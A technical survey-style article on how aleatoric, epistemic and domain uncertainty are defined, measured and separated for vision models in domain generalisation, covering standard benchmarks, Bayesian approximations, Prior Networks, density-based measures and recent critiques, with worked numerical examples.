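# Aleatoric, epistemic and domain uncertainty in domain generalisation for vision models

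## Classifying images from domains never seen in training

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from one or more sources so that it works on data from a source not used in training. In a typical computer vision example, a researcher trains a classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven kinds of thing (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people) and then tests it on sketches of the same seven. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) provided the images for this test. Its plain baseline, an early deep network called AlexNet tuned on the three training styles together, labelled 54.07% of the sketches correctly. When photographs were held back instead, the same method labelled 87.70% of them correctly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a larger network and more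 varied training images to raise the two figures to 79.1% and 97.8%, which narrowed the gap between sketches and photographs but did not close it.

Some of that gap probably comes from pretraining. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they had already been trained on photographs even when the researchers held that style back.

In this literature, a domain is a set of images that share a source or style, such as sketches or one hospital's scans. Formally, each domain d has its own probability distribution P(Xᵈ, Yᵈ) over images X and labels Y. Source domains supply the training data, and the target domain is the one on which the model must work after training.

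Domain generalisation is easily confused with domain adaptation, in which the developer also has target images during training, usually without labels, and adjusts the model to them. Domain generalisation allows no target images during training. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, makes this distinction in its definitions. Li and colleagues defend the harder setting on practical grounds, since a large set of target images may not exist for a rare style of art.

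Out-of-distribution detection aims to reject inputs rather than classify them. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Neither label is correct, so the useful response is to reject the picture. A sketch of a giraffe does have a correct label among the seven, so a method that only rejected it would fail at domain generalisation, even though rejecting images from unfamiliar domains might be prudent in a hospital.

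### What changes between domains

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the distribution of images, P(X), differs between domains, from concept shift, where the rule that connects an image to its label, P(Y|X), differs. Most authors add that this rule stays fixed in pure covariate shift.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a good example of covariate shift. A commercial recognition service labelled a photo of a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a photo of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. This is covariate shift because the kind of image changed while the rule for labelling it stayed the same.

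The usual example of a shift in the label rule is Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or blue. Each image has one of two labels, which depends noisily on the digit's shape and colour. Shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every domain, but colour matches the label in 10% of images in one domain, 20% in another and 90% in the third. A model trained on the first two domains learns to predict the label that doesn't match the colour, which works there but fails on the third. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 10.0% accuracy on the third domain for ordinary training, which is far below chance and exactly what a classifier would score if it used colour alone. Every combination of shape and colour also occurs in the training domains, so no single image from the third domain looks unfamiliar. An uncertainty estimate that responds to unfamiliar images therefore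 gives little warning, even though the model misclassifies 90% of the images.

Label frequencies can also change. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of video from head-mounted cameras, calls this prior shift and finds it in its own data when it holds out one filming location. Real datasets mix the kinds of shift, but according to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the domains in the standard image collections other than Colored MNIST change the images and probably carry no information about the true label rule. Good results on those collections are therefore much stronger evidence about covariate shift than about the other kinds.

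### The test and the datasets

In the standard test, a researcher trains a model on all domains but one, measures its accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this until each domain has been left out once. PACS, the dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in the opening example, yields four accuracies and their average.

Training settings such as the learning rate and stopping point are hard to choose in domain generalisation. Developers normally choose them by checking accuracy on spare data that resemble the test data, but here no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three selection rules. The first sets aside part of each source domain and picks the settings that do best on those parts pooled together. The second holds out each source domain in turn and tests on it as if it were the target. The third, which they call an oracle and do not accept as a valid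 benchmark, picks settings by accuracy on the target domain itself. With ordinary training on PACS, these three rules gave average accuracies of 85.7%, 83.3% and 87.1%, in that order. The four best earlier PACS results they collected ranged from 83.1% to 84.5%, so changing only the selection rule moved the score by more than the gap between those results. A reported gain of a point or two therefore means little unless both methods chose their settings in the same way.

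The table lists the datasets that recur in the uncertainty literature. Except in the last row, the sizes are for the versions in DomainBed, the shared software and test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | four photo collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 |
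| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | art, clipart, product, real-world |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | camera traps at four locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 10,000 test images per corruption and severity | 10 | usually 15 artificial corruptions, each at five severities |

The PACS domains are unequal in size, with 1,670 photographs and 3,929 sketches according to *Fuse and Attend* (2022). They also differ more from one another than the domains of VLCS, where every image is a photograph and the domains differ in who collected them and how. Li and colleagues compared training within a domain to training on the others, and found an average drop of 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the dataset's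 product images as coming from Amazon's website and having no background.

TerraIncognita, the most natural of the collections, contains images from heat- or motion-triggered cameras in the wild, and each camera location is a domain. In the original, larger version, with 57,868 images from 20 locations, Beery and colleagues found an error rate of 19.06% at locations seen in training and 41.04% at new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double that at familiar ones. The mix of species was similar across the two groups of locations, so prior shift probably does not explain the difference.

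In Corrupted CIFAR-10, unlike the other datasets, the model trains on a single source domain of small, clean photographs, and the targets are copies of the test images altered by noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions such as JPEG compression. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists the usual 15 corruptions, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts 19, including the extras. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) describes their severity as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". Heavy corruption can destroy the information that identifies the object, so the dataset mixes domain change with plain noise, and experiments that try to separate the uncertainty due to each must account for this.

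It is debatable how realistic this is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the best way to classify cartoons would be to label a few cartoons, and they suggest scans from different hospitals as a better test. *From Small to Large* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from small networks with special training objectives to large multimodal models with extensive pre-training. Such models have very likely been trained on sketches, which weakens the claim that the target domain is unseen.

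### Ordinary training as the baseline

Every method in the field has to beat empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which means training on all the source domains pooled together. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of predicting f(x) when the label is y, and ERM searches for the parameters that make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Nothing in this sum records which domain an image came from. ERM has nonetheless proved very hard to beat in like-for-like comparisons.

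Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns a single model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that this model will normally differ from the one with the lowest true risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution rather than the training sample. This holds even if the test data come from the training distribution. Other parameter settings may fit the training images about as well but classify new ones differently, and a single model does not represent those alternatives.

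### Averaging over many models

Bayesian prediction keeps the alternatives. It starts from a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over the parameters θ that expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive. For neural networks this is usually a standard Gaussian, which favours small weights. The likelihood p(D|θ) then measures how probable the training labels D are under each setting. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, p(θ|D), the distribution over parameters after training. The prediction for an image x is an average over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

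p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Suppose a model had only three possible parameter settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a sketch of a dog, they give "dog" probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, and "horse" the rest. The most probable setting alone predicts "horse". The weighted average gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.61, which corrects the prediction. The spread between 0.4 and 0.9 is also useful because it shows how much the predictions for this image vary among settings that all fit the training data.

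The formula is also limited under domain shift because D contains only source images. If two settings fit those images equally well, their relative weight is the same as in the prior, no matter how differently they classify sketches.

A modern network has millions of parameters, and nobody can compute the integral exactly. Four approximations dominate.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions q(θ), typically Gaussians. *Bayesian Domain Invariant Learning via Posterior Generalization of Parameter Distributions* (Shen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the quantity to minimise as KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)] − E_q[log p(D|θ)]. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior p(θ), and the second decreases as parameters drawn from q fit the training data better.

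During ordinary training, dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the outputs. Each run uses a slightly different network, and these networks serve as approximate samples from the posterior.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the parameters of a trained network. The Gaussian's width depends on the curvature of the loss, and it is wider where the loss is flatter because more parameter values fit almost equally well. Practitioners often apply the method only to the last layer to save computation.

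A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, giving each network equal weight. Gawlikowski and colleagues explain that training is random and reaches different solutions on different runs. These solutions can disagree markedly on single images. The equal weights are not posterior probabilities, so whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian is partly a matter of taste. An ensemble requires several full training runs, but it captures differences between solutions that the Laplace approximation misses, since a Gaussian around one solution describes only the neighbourhood of that solution.

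### Calibration and likelihood

Papers on these methods often report calibration and log-likelihood as well as accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that labels with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the test images into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images. The log-likelihood is the average of log p(y|x) for the true labels. It is never above zero, higher values are better, and confident mistakes lower it sharply.

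Calibration error and log-likelihood can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, suppose a seven-class model labels 54% of sketches correctly, assigns 90% confidence to every answer and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining classes. Its calibration error is 36 points and its log-likelihood is about −1.94. Lowering the confidence to 54% on every image, and again spreading the rest evenly, reduces the calibration error to zero and raises the log-likelihood to about −1.51 without changing any label. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, while the other two measures depend on how large the probabilities are. The adjusted model's confidence also can't help decide which sketches to pass to a human, because it is the same for every sketch. When a paper claims that a Bayesian method "generalises better", the reader has to check which of these measures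 improved.

### Two questions about uncertainty

Much of this work is motivated by the hope that different kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the model is right, because the image is noisy or ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, given limited training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, whereas nothing can settle the coin toss in advance. Some authors add domain uncertainty, which arises because the input may come from a domain unlike the training domains. They measure it sometimes per image and sometimes per domain.

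One question is whether aleatoric, epistemic and domain uncertainty can be separated in practice, so that each estimate responds only to its own source. Another is whether using these estimates during training makes a classifier more accurate on a domain it has never seen. A method could succeed at either and fail at the other. For example, an estimate that confuses noisy images with unfamiliar ones might still be useful for training, and well-separated estimates might not change any predicted labels.

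## Formulas for data noise, model uncertainty and domain uncertainty

Most formulas for these uncertainties use entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For class probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the entropy in bits is H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. The maximum is 1 bit for two classes and about 2.8 bits for the seven classes of PACS.

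### The two-way split

The usual way to divide up the uncertainty compares the entropy of the averaged prediction, p(y|x,D), with the average entropy of the individual predictions, p(y|x,θ):

H[p(y|x,D)] = E_θ H[p(y|x,θ)] + I(y;θ|x,D)

E_θ means an average over the posterior. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second is the epistemic part, which is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. It is zero if all the models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ. In practice, researchers compute the total and the aleatoric part from a few sampled networks or ensemble members, then subtract the aleatoric part from the total to get the epistemic part.

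In the earlier example, the three settings gave the sketch of a dog "dog" probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. The weighted average of these probabilities is 0.61, which has an entropy of 0.96 bits. The three individual entropies average 0.80 bits, which leaves 0.16 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If all three settings had given "dog" a probability of 0.61, the total would still be 0.96 bits, but all of it would be aleatoric. The averaged prediction alone therefore can't show which kind of uncertainty is present.

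*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) traces the mutual information formula to a 1956 paper on the design of experiments, where it measured how much one would learn about a parameter from an observation. It credits Gal and co-authors with linking the formula to the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in 2016 and 2017.

### Learned noise and the variance split

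For numerical outputs, such as the distance from a camera to each point in a scene, variance plays the role of entropy. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, had a network output a variance σ²(x) alongside its prediction f(x), and trained it to minimise the average of

(y − f(x))² / 2σ²(x) + ½ log σ²(x)

A larger variance reduces the effect of a large error on the first term but increases the second term. For an error of fixed size, the sum is smallest when σ²(x) equals the squared error. The network therefore learns to output a large variance for the kinds of image on which it makes large errors, without any labels for noisy images. For classification, Kendall and Gal added random noise with a learned variance to each class score, drew many noisy versions of the scores and averaged the resulting probabilities.

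The learned variance covers only the aleatoric part. Sampling several parameter settings supplies the rest through the law of total variance, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write as

Var(y|x,D) = E_θ[Var(y|x,θ)] + Var_θ(E[y|x,θ])

The first term averages the sampled networks' output variances, and the second measures how far apart their predictions are. The same law applies to labels coded as numbers. With 1 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", the sketch has a total variance of 0.238, of which 0.189 is aleatoric and 0.049 epistemic. The epistemic share is 21%, compared with 17% under the entropy split, so even the proportions depend on the choice of measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies the variance split to each class separately. It also proves that these measures satisfy several axioms, one of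 which requires epistemic uncertainty to rise whenever the predictions spread further apart while their average stays the same.

The learned variance σ²(x) can be unreliable under domain shift because it is the output of a network that has seen only source images. If all the training images were photographs, nothing in the loss makes the variance correct for a sketch. Training f and σ² together can also let errors in one distort the other. A talk abstract on iMechanica (2026) describes a method that trains the prediction first, fits a separate variance network to the remaining errors, and then samples parameters with the variance held fixed. Its developers present this as a solution to the separation problem, but the second network still depends on errors measured on the training data.

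### A distribution over class probabilities

Neither of these splits has a term for the domain. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) adds one, called distributional uncertainty. An ordinary classifier can give nearly equal class probabilities either because a familiar kind of image is ambiguous or because the image is unlike anything in training. A Bayesian method would separate the two cases if its sampled networks agreed near the training data and disagreed far from it, but Malinin and Gales argue that nobody knows how to choose a prior and an approximation that would guarantee this for a large network.

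They therefore put another variable, μ, between the parameters and the label. It is a vector of class probabilities, and the prediction becomes a double integral:

p(y|x,D) = ∬ p(y|μ) p(μ|x,θ) p(θ|D) dμ dθ

To draw a label from this formula, one first draws parameters θ from the posterior. The network with those parameters outputs a distribution over probability vectors. One draws a vector μ from that distribution, then draws the label with the probabilities in μ. Uncertainty about θ is epistemic, uncertainty about μ given θ is distributional, and the randomness that remains given μ is aleatoric.

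A Prior Network is a network that outputs the middle distribution directly. Malinin and Gales use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ for each class. The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters, and a larger α₀ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that average. The mutual information between the label and μ measures the distributional uncertainty:

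I(y;μ|x) = H[E μ] − E H[μ]

For example, in a two-class problem, an output with parameters (50, 50) and one with parameters (1, 1) both give the classes equal predicted probabilities and a total entropy of 1 bit. With (50, 50), μ is usually close to one half (its standard deviation is 0.05), and the mutual information is only 0.007 bits, which would suit a familiar but ambiguous image. With (1, 1), every value of μ is equally likely, and the mutual information is 0.279 bits, which would suit an unfamiliar image.

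Ordinary training can't teach a network to make this distinction, because the usual loss depends only on the average probabilities, which stay the same when every αₖ is multiplied by ten. Malinin and Gales therefore train with two goals. For images from the training domain, the output should be close to a sharp Dirichlet centred on the correct class. For images from outside it, the output should be close to the flat Dirichlet, in which every parameter equals 1. The outside images may come from an image generator or another dataset, and the developer's choice of them partly determines what the domain term responds to. If they are all textures, for example, the term may not respond to sketches.

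Experiments with the Prior Network support the idea for inputs with unknown classes. The score for each measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random foreign image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the foreign data, the Prior Network's best measure reached 98.5%, while an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout reached at most 90.8%.

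A harder test added strong noise to handwritten digits in both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as the foreign images. The ordinary network's entropy scored 58.4%, down from 98.8% without noise. The Prior Network's mutual information fell to 22.3%, well below guessing, even though the theory assigns it to distributional uncertainty. The differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which measures how flat the distribution over μ is, still scored 99.8%. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that it also captures some data uncertainty, so the measure that worked best did not isolate distributional uncertainty.

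Malinin and Gales also replaced the posterior over θ with a single trained network. This removed epistemic uncertainty from their calculation, so the Prior Networks they tested represent only two of the formula's three layers of uncertainty. Since the foreign images had no correct label among the training classes, these results concern rejecting such images rather than domain generalisation.

Evidential networks also output a Dirichlet distribution. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, describe the original version, in which the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class and sets αₖ = eₖ + 1. The reported uncertainty is K/S, where S is the sum of the αₖ. It equals 1 when the evidence is zero, and for seven classes it drops to 0.1 when the evidence adds up to 63. Liu and colleagues interpret this number as distributional uncertainty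 and show that, for large S, the mutual information between the label and μ is close to (K − 1)/(2S) in natural-log units, so both quantities fall as evidence accumulates. Both theory and experiments have raised doubts about whether a trained network assigns little evidence to unfamiliar images.

### The density of the image

Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, attach the domain term to the image itself. Writing X and Y for the training images and labels, x* and y* for a new pair, and M for a model, they factor the probability of the whole pair:

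p(x*,y*|X,Y) = p(x*|X) ∫ p(M|x*,X,Y) p(y*|x*,X,Y,M) dM

The first factor is the density of the new image under the distribution of the training images, and a low density means high domain uncertainty. This density does not depend on labels or a classifier, so a researcher could estimate it before training a classifier. The posterior over models represents epistemic uncertainty, and the label distribution under a given model represents aleatoric uncertainty.

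Brando and colleagues use a simple curve-fitting example to show why they want a separate factor. One interval has few training points, so the density is low. The networks in an ensemble still make similar predictions there because the points on either side determine the shape of the curve, so domain uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low. They expect this may change with high-dimensional inputs, but point out that nothing guarantees that a naive ensemble will disagree more where the density is lower. Something similar could happen with images if all the networks share pretraining and make the same mistake on a sketch.

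In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando make the stronger claim that only the joint distribution p(x,y|D) represents uncertainty coherently. They argue that a label distribution p(y|x,D) assumes x is a valid input, and that no way of splitting this distribution into aleatoric and epistemic parts can test that assumption. Brando also wrote the earlier proposal, so the position paper continues that work and isn't independent support for it.

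The joint distribution of image and label is awkward to use as a single score. The scale of a density depends on the units of measurement. Recording pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 multiplies the density by 255 for every value in the image, so a researcher can rank images by density but can't add it to an entropy in bits. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the log-densities of two such images can easily differ by hundreds, while the log-probabilities of their labels usually differ by only a few units. The product of image density and label probability would then depend almost entirely on the image, so a user who wanted to know about the label would have to look at the two factors separately.

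The more serious objection is that density models can rate images unlike their training data as likely. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three types of density model on CIFAR-10, which contains images of common objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. All three gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes the same concern for a model trained on small pictures of clothing and then given handwritten digits.

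One reason is that simple images tend to get high densities. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a training image comes independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the values in a foreign set have the same mean but half the variance. Under the exact training density, the natural log of the density is on average 768 higher for the foreign images, because their values lie closer to the mean. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* that a good approximation of the true distribution will give foreign data a low likelihood.

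Sketches consist of a few lines on a plain background, so a density model trained on photographs could plausibly rate them as more typical than photographs. This would reverse the intended meaning of the domain term.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. Its score corrects for complexity, which let density models detect out-of-distribution images as well as the best methods of the time, and in some cases better. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) still describes the failure of likelihood-based detection as a particular problem for data simpler than the training set, so the uncorrected likelihood remained unreliable.

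*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) describes other methods, which avoid modelling pixels by measuring how far an image lies from the training data in a trained network's features, for example by the distance to the nearest class average. These methods don't need the full density, but their results depend on which features the network learned. If it learned to ignore texture, images that differ from the training data mainly in texture will still lie close to that data in feature space.

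*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and a model's prediction for it. This is close to what Aldoma and colleagues recommend, but the method was developed for scientific problems with numerical outputs, such as weather forecasting. The paper doesn't show that the joint likelihood works for classifying images from new domains.

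### The domain as a hidden variable

A developer with several source domains usually knows which domain each training image came from. For a new image, the domain d is unknown and can be treated as a hidden variable with its own probabilities. If the classifier can make a prediction for each possible domain, p(y|x,θ,d), the chain rule of information theory gives another three-way split:

H[p(y|x,D)] = E H[p(y|x,θ,d)] + I(y;θ|d) + I(y;d)

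The three terms on the right are for a fixed image x and fixed training data D. The first is the average entropy when the parameters and the domain are known. The second is the disagreement among models within a domain, and the third is the disagreement between domains after averaging over the models.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. There are two equally likely domains, with two equally likely models in each, and each entry is the probability of the first of two classes.

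| Domain | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overall average is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits. The averages for the two domains have entropies of 0.722 and 0.881 bits, or 0.802 on average. The domain term is the entropy that learning the domain would remove, 0.993 − 0.802 = 0.191 bits. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the four separate predictions, 0.705 bits. The epistemic term is the difference between the two average entropies, 0.802 − 0.705 = 0.097 bits. The three terms add up to 0.993 bits.

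The epistemic and domain terms depend on the order in which they are computed. The split could instead start with the information gained by learning the parameters, and then add the information gained by also learning the domain. If each column is one parameter setting shared by both domains, the epistemic term would then be 0.067 bits and the domain term 0.221 bits, while the total and the aleatoric term would stay the same. Any paper that reports such a split needs to state which order it uses.

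A larger limitation is that d ranges only over the source domains. A classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has no separate prediction for the sketch domain, so for a sketch, the domain term can only show whether the predictions for the three source domains differ.

Colored MNIST is an example where this fails, because colour usually contradicts the label in both training domains but matches it in the third. For an image whose shape and colour both indicate label 1, the best possible predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.25 in the first domain and 0.43 in the second. Both are below 0.5, so both lead to the wrong answer in the third domain, where the true probability is 0.96. With equal weights on the two training domains, the domain term is only 0.03 bits, because it measures how much the known domains disagree and not how much the new domain differs from them.

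### What the three domain terms measure

All three proposals define a domain term for a single image. To describe a whole domain, a researcher must average that term over many images or compare the two sets of images directly. The table shows what each term measures and one way it can miss a change of domain.

| Proposal | Domain term | Can miss a new domain when |
|---|---|---|
| Malinin and Gales | spread of the distribution over class probabilities | the foreign images used in training were of a different kind |
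| Brando and colleagues | density of the image under the training images | the new images are simpler than the training images |
| Hidden domain variable | disagreement between the predictions for the source domains | the source domains agree on the wrong label |

The terms can also conflict on a familiar image. Suppose two source hospitals label the same borderline finding differently, and a new scan could have come from either. Both hospitals produced many similar scans, so the scan's density is high and Brando and colleagues' factor indicates little domain uncertainty. The hidden-variable term is large, however, because the label depends on which hospital made the scan. Results about one of these terms therefore don't necessarily apply to the others, even if they are all described as "domain" or "distributional".

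### A third kind or a part of epistemic uncertainty

Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the Bayesian framework counts distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty, but they separate the two because distributional uncertainty calls for a different response, namely collecting training data from the new distribution. Other researchers class the same quantities as epistemic. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups Prior Networks with methods that model epistemic uncertainty directly, and *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* equates low density under the training data with high epistemic uncertainty. Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2025), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, define epistemic error to also cover test data that differ from several training sources.

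The argument for treating domain uncertainty as epistemic is that a lack of knowledge causes it and better knowledge removes it. Haußmann and colleagues list domain shift as one of four epistemic sources, alongside variation between training runs, limited data, and a family of models that can't represent the truth. They measure domain shift by the difference between the label rules p(y|x) in the training and test domains. Under pure covariate shift that difference is zero, even though the model has to make predictions on images far from its training data. Their measure therefore works well for shifts in the label rule but misses covariate shift, which is the main type of shift in the standard image collections. They also warn that many methods' uncertainty estimates don't rise when the domain changes.

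An undated blog post, *Distributional Uncertainty*, argues that whether distributional uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on which classes the classifier can output. If a new image belongs to a class outside that list, training can't make the prediction correct, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for that classifier. Adding an "undefined" class with training examples would make it epistemic. In domain generalisation the classes stay the same, so this argument favours treating the uncertainty as epistemic.

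Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and they measure it with mutual information. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses inputs of two types, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All training inputs are of type 0, and their labels are fair coin flips independent of J. For an input of type 1, the label equals J. The mutual information between J and that label is 1 bit, so the standard measure classifies all the uncertainty about the label as epistemic. Any number of extra type 0 examples would leave this uncertainty at 1 bit, but one labelled type 1 example would remove it.

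Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect, and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would. Domain uncertainty fits the second part well. If a small fraction ε of the training data comes from the other type, the uncertainty eventually falls, but this takes on the order of 1/ε examples. With one sketch in every 10,000 images, a dataset of a few hundred images would hardly help.

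The construction is extreme. Photographs and sketches of giraffes share a shape, so a model can learn something about the sketches from the photographs. Real domains probably lie between complete separation and full overlap. Still, the result gives a practical reason to report domain uncertainty separately, even if one classifies it as epistemic, because collecting more images from the source domains may not reduce it.

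Young also questions whether disagreement between the networks in an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. In the cases covered by the proofs, this disagreement either shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive, or depends on the size of the random starting weights. An ensemble's disagreement about a sketch could therefore partly reflect how its developer initialised the networks.

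*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) proposes a different third category, "ontological" uncertainty, about whether the variables, categories and family of models are adequate. A new domain can raise this uncertainty, for example when a hospital uses a diagnosis missing from the training labels. Ontological uncertainty is broader than domain uncertainty because the categories may be inadequate for the training domains too.

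### Criticism of the two original kinds

Recent critics also question the aleatoric–epistemic distinction itself, partly on the grounds that the boundary depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin toss, the standard example of irreducible chance. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the outcome better than chance, so the uncertainty would change from aleatoric to epistemic. Similarly, a classifier that receives only a blurred photograph can't resolve the ambiguity, but a system that can request a second photograph might. Haußmann and colleagues accept this dependence for practical cases but exempt quantum randomness, which standard theory treats as irreducible under any model.

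Another complaint is that the same words refer to incompatible quantities. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, consider a case where training has left just two possible models, one that gives a class a probability of 0 and one that gives it 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the possible models, it is at its maximum, and the mutual information is 1 bit when the models are equally likely. If it means the number of models still possible, it is close to zero. A flat distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1 has the most epistemic uncertainty by the second definition, because it leaves every model possible. By the first definition it has less than the two-model case, with mutual information of just 0.28 bits.

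Malinin and Gales train their network to output a flat distribution for unfamiliar images. *JUCAL* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating both uncertainties together, uses the flat distribution only for cases with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For purely epistemic cases, it concentrates probability near several of the extremes, where each possible model confidently predicts a different class. An unfamiliar but clear sketch should arguably produce that pattern, and a network trained to give a flat output would overstate how ambiguous the sketch is.

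There is also no agreement on whether errors caused by too simple a model are aleatoric or epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a linear model fitted to a curved relationship. More data won't remove its error, which suggests the error is aleatoric, but a more flexible model would, which suggests it is epistemic. They recommend keeping both words as loose descriptions while stating exactly which uncertainty a method estimates and for what task. They also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty correlate strongly, so the problem lies in the estimates as well as the terminology.

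Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise the entropy split. They define reducible uncertainty as the fall in entropy that unlimited new data would produce. Mutual information only estimates this fall, and the estimate can be far off.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any toss. The split gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the coin is fair, endless tosses will still leave 1 bit of uncertainty, so none of the original total was reducible. If it always lands heads, endless tosses will remove the entire bit. The split is correct on average over all the coins considered possible, but it can be badly wrong for a particular coin. The problem is worse for a classifier facing a new domain, because its posterior may give little weight to the models that would work there.

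For the same reason, Bickford Smith and colleagues call it misleading to claim, as Kendall and Gal did, that aleatoric uncertainty stays constant on unfamiliar inputs while epistemic uncertainty rises. The average entropy of the sampled models' predictions only estimates the irreducible uncertainty, and it can rise or fall on inputs far from the training data.

Their alternative starts from the decision that the prediction has to support. One chooses a loss, finds the action with the lowest expected loss under current beliefs, and uses that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. Squared error gives variance and logarithmic loss gives entropy, which is why the two splits at the beginning gave different proportions.

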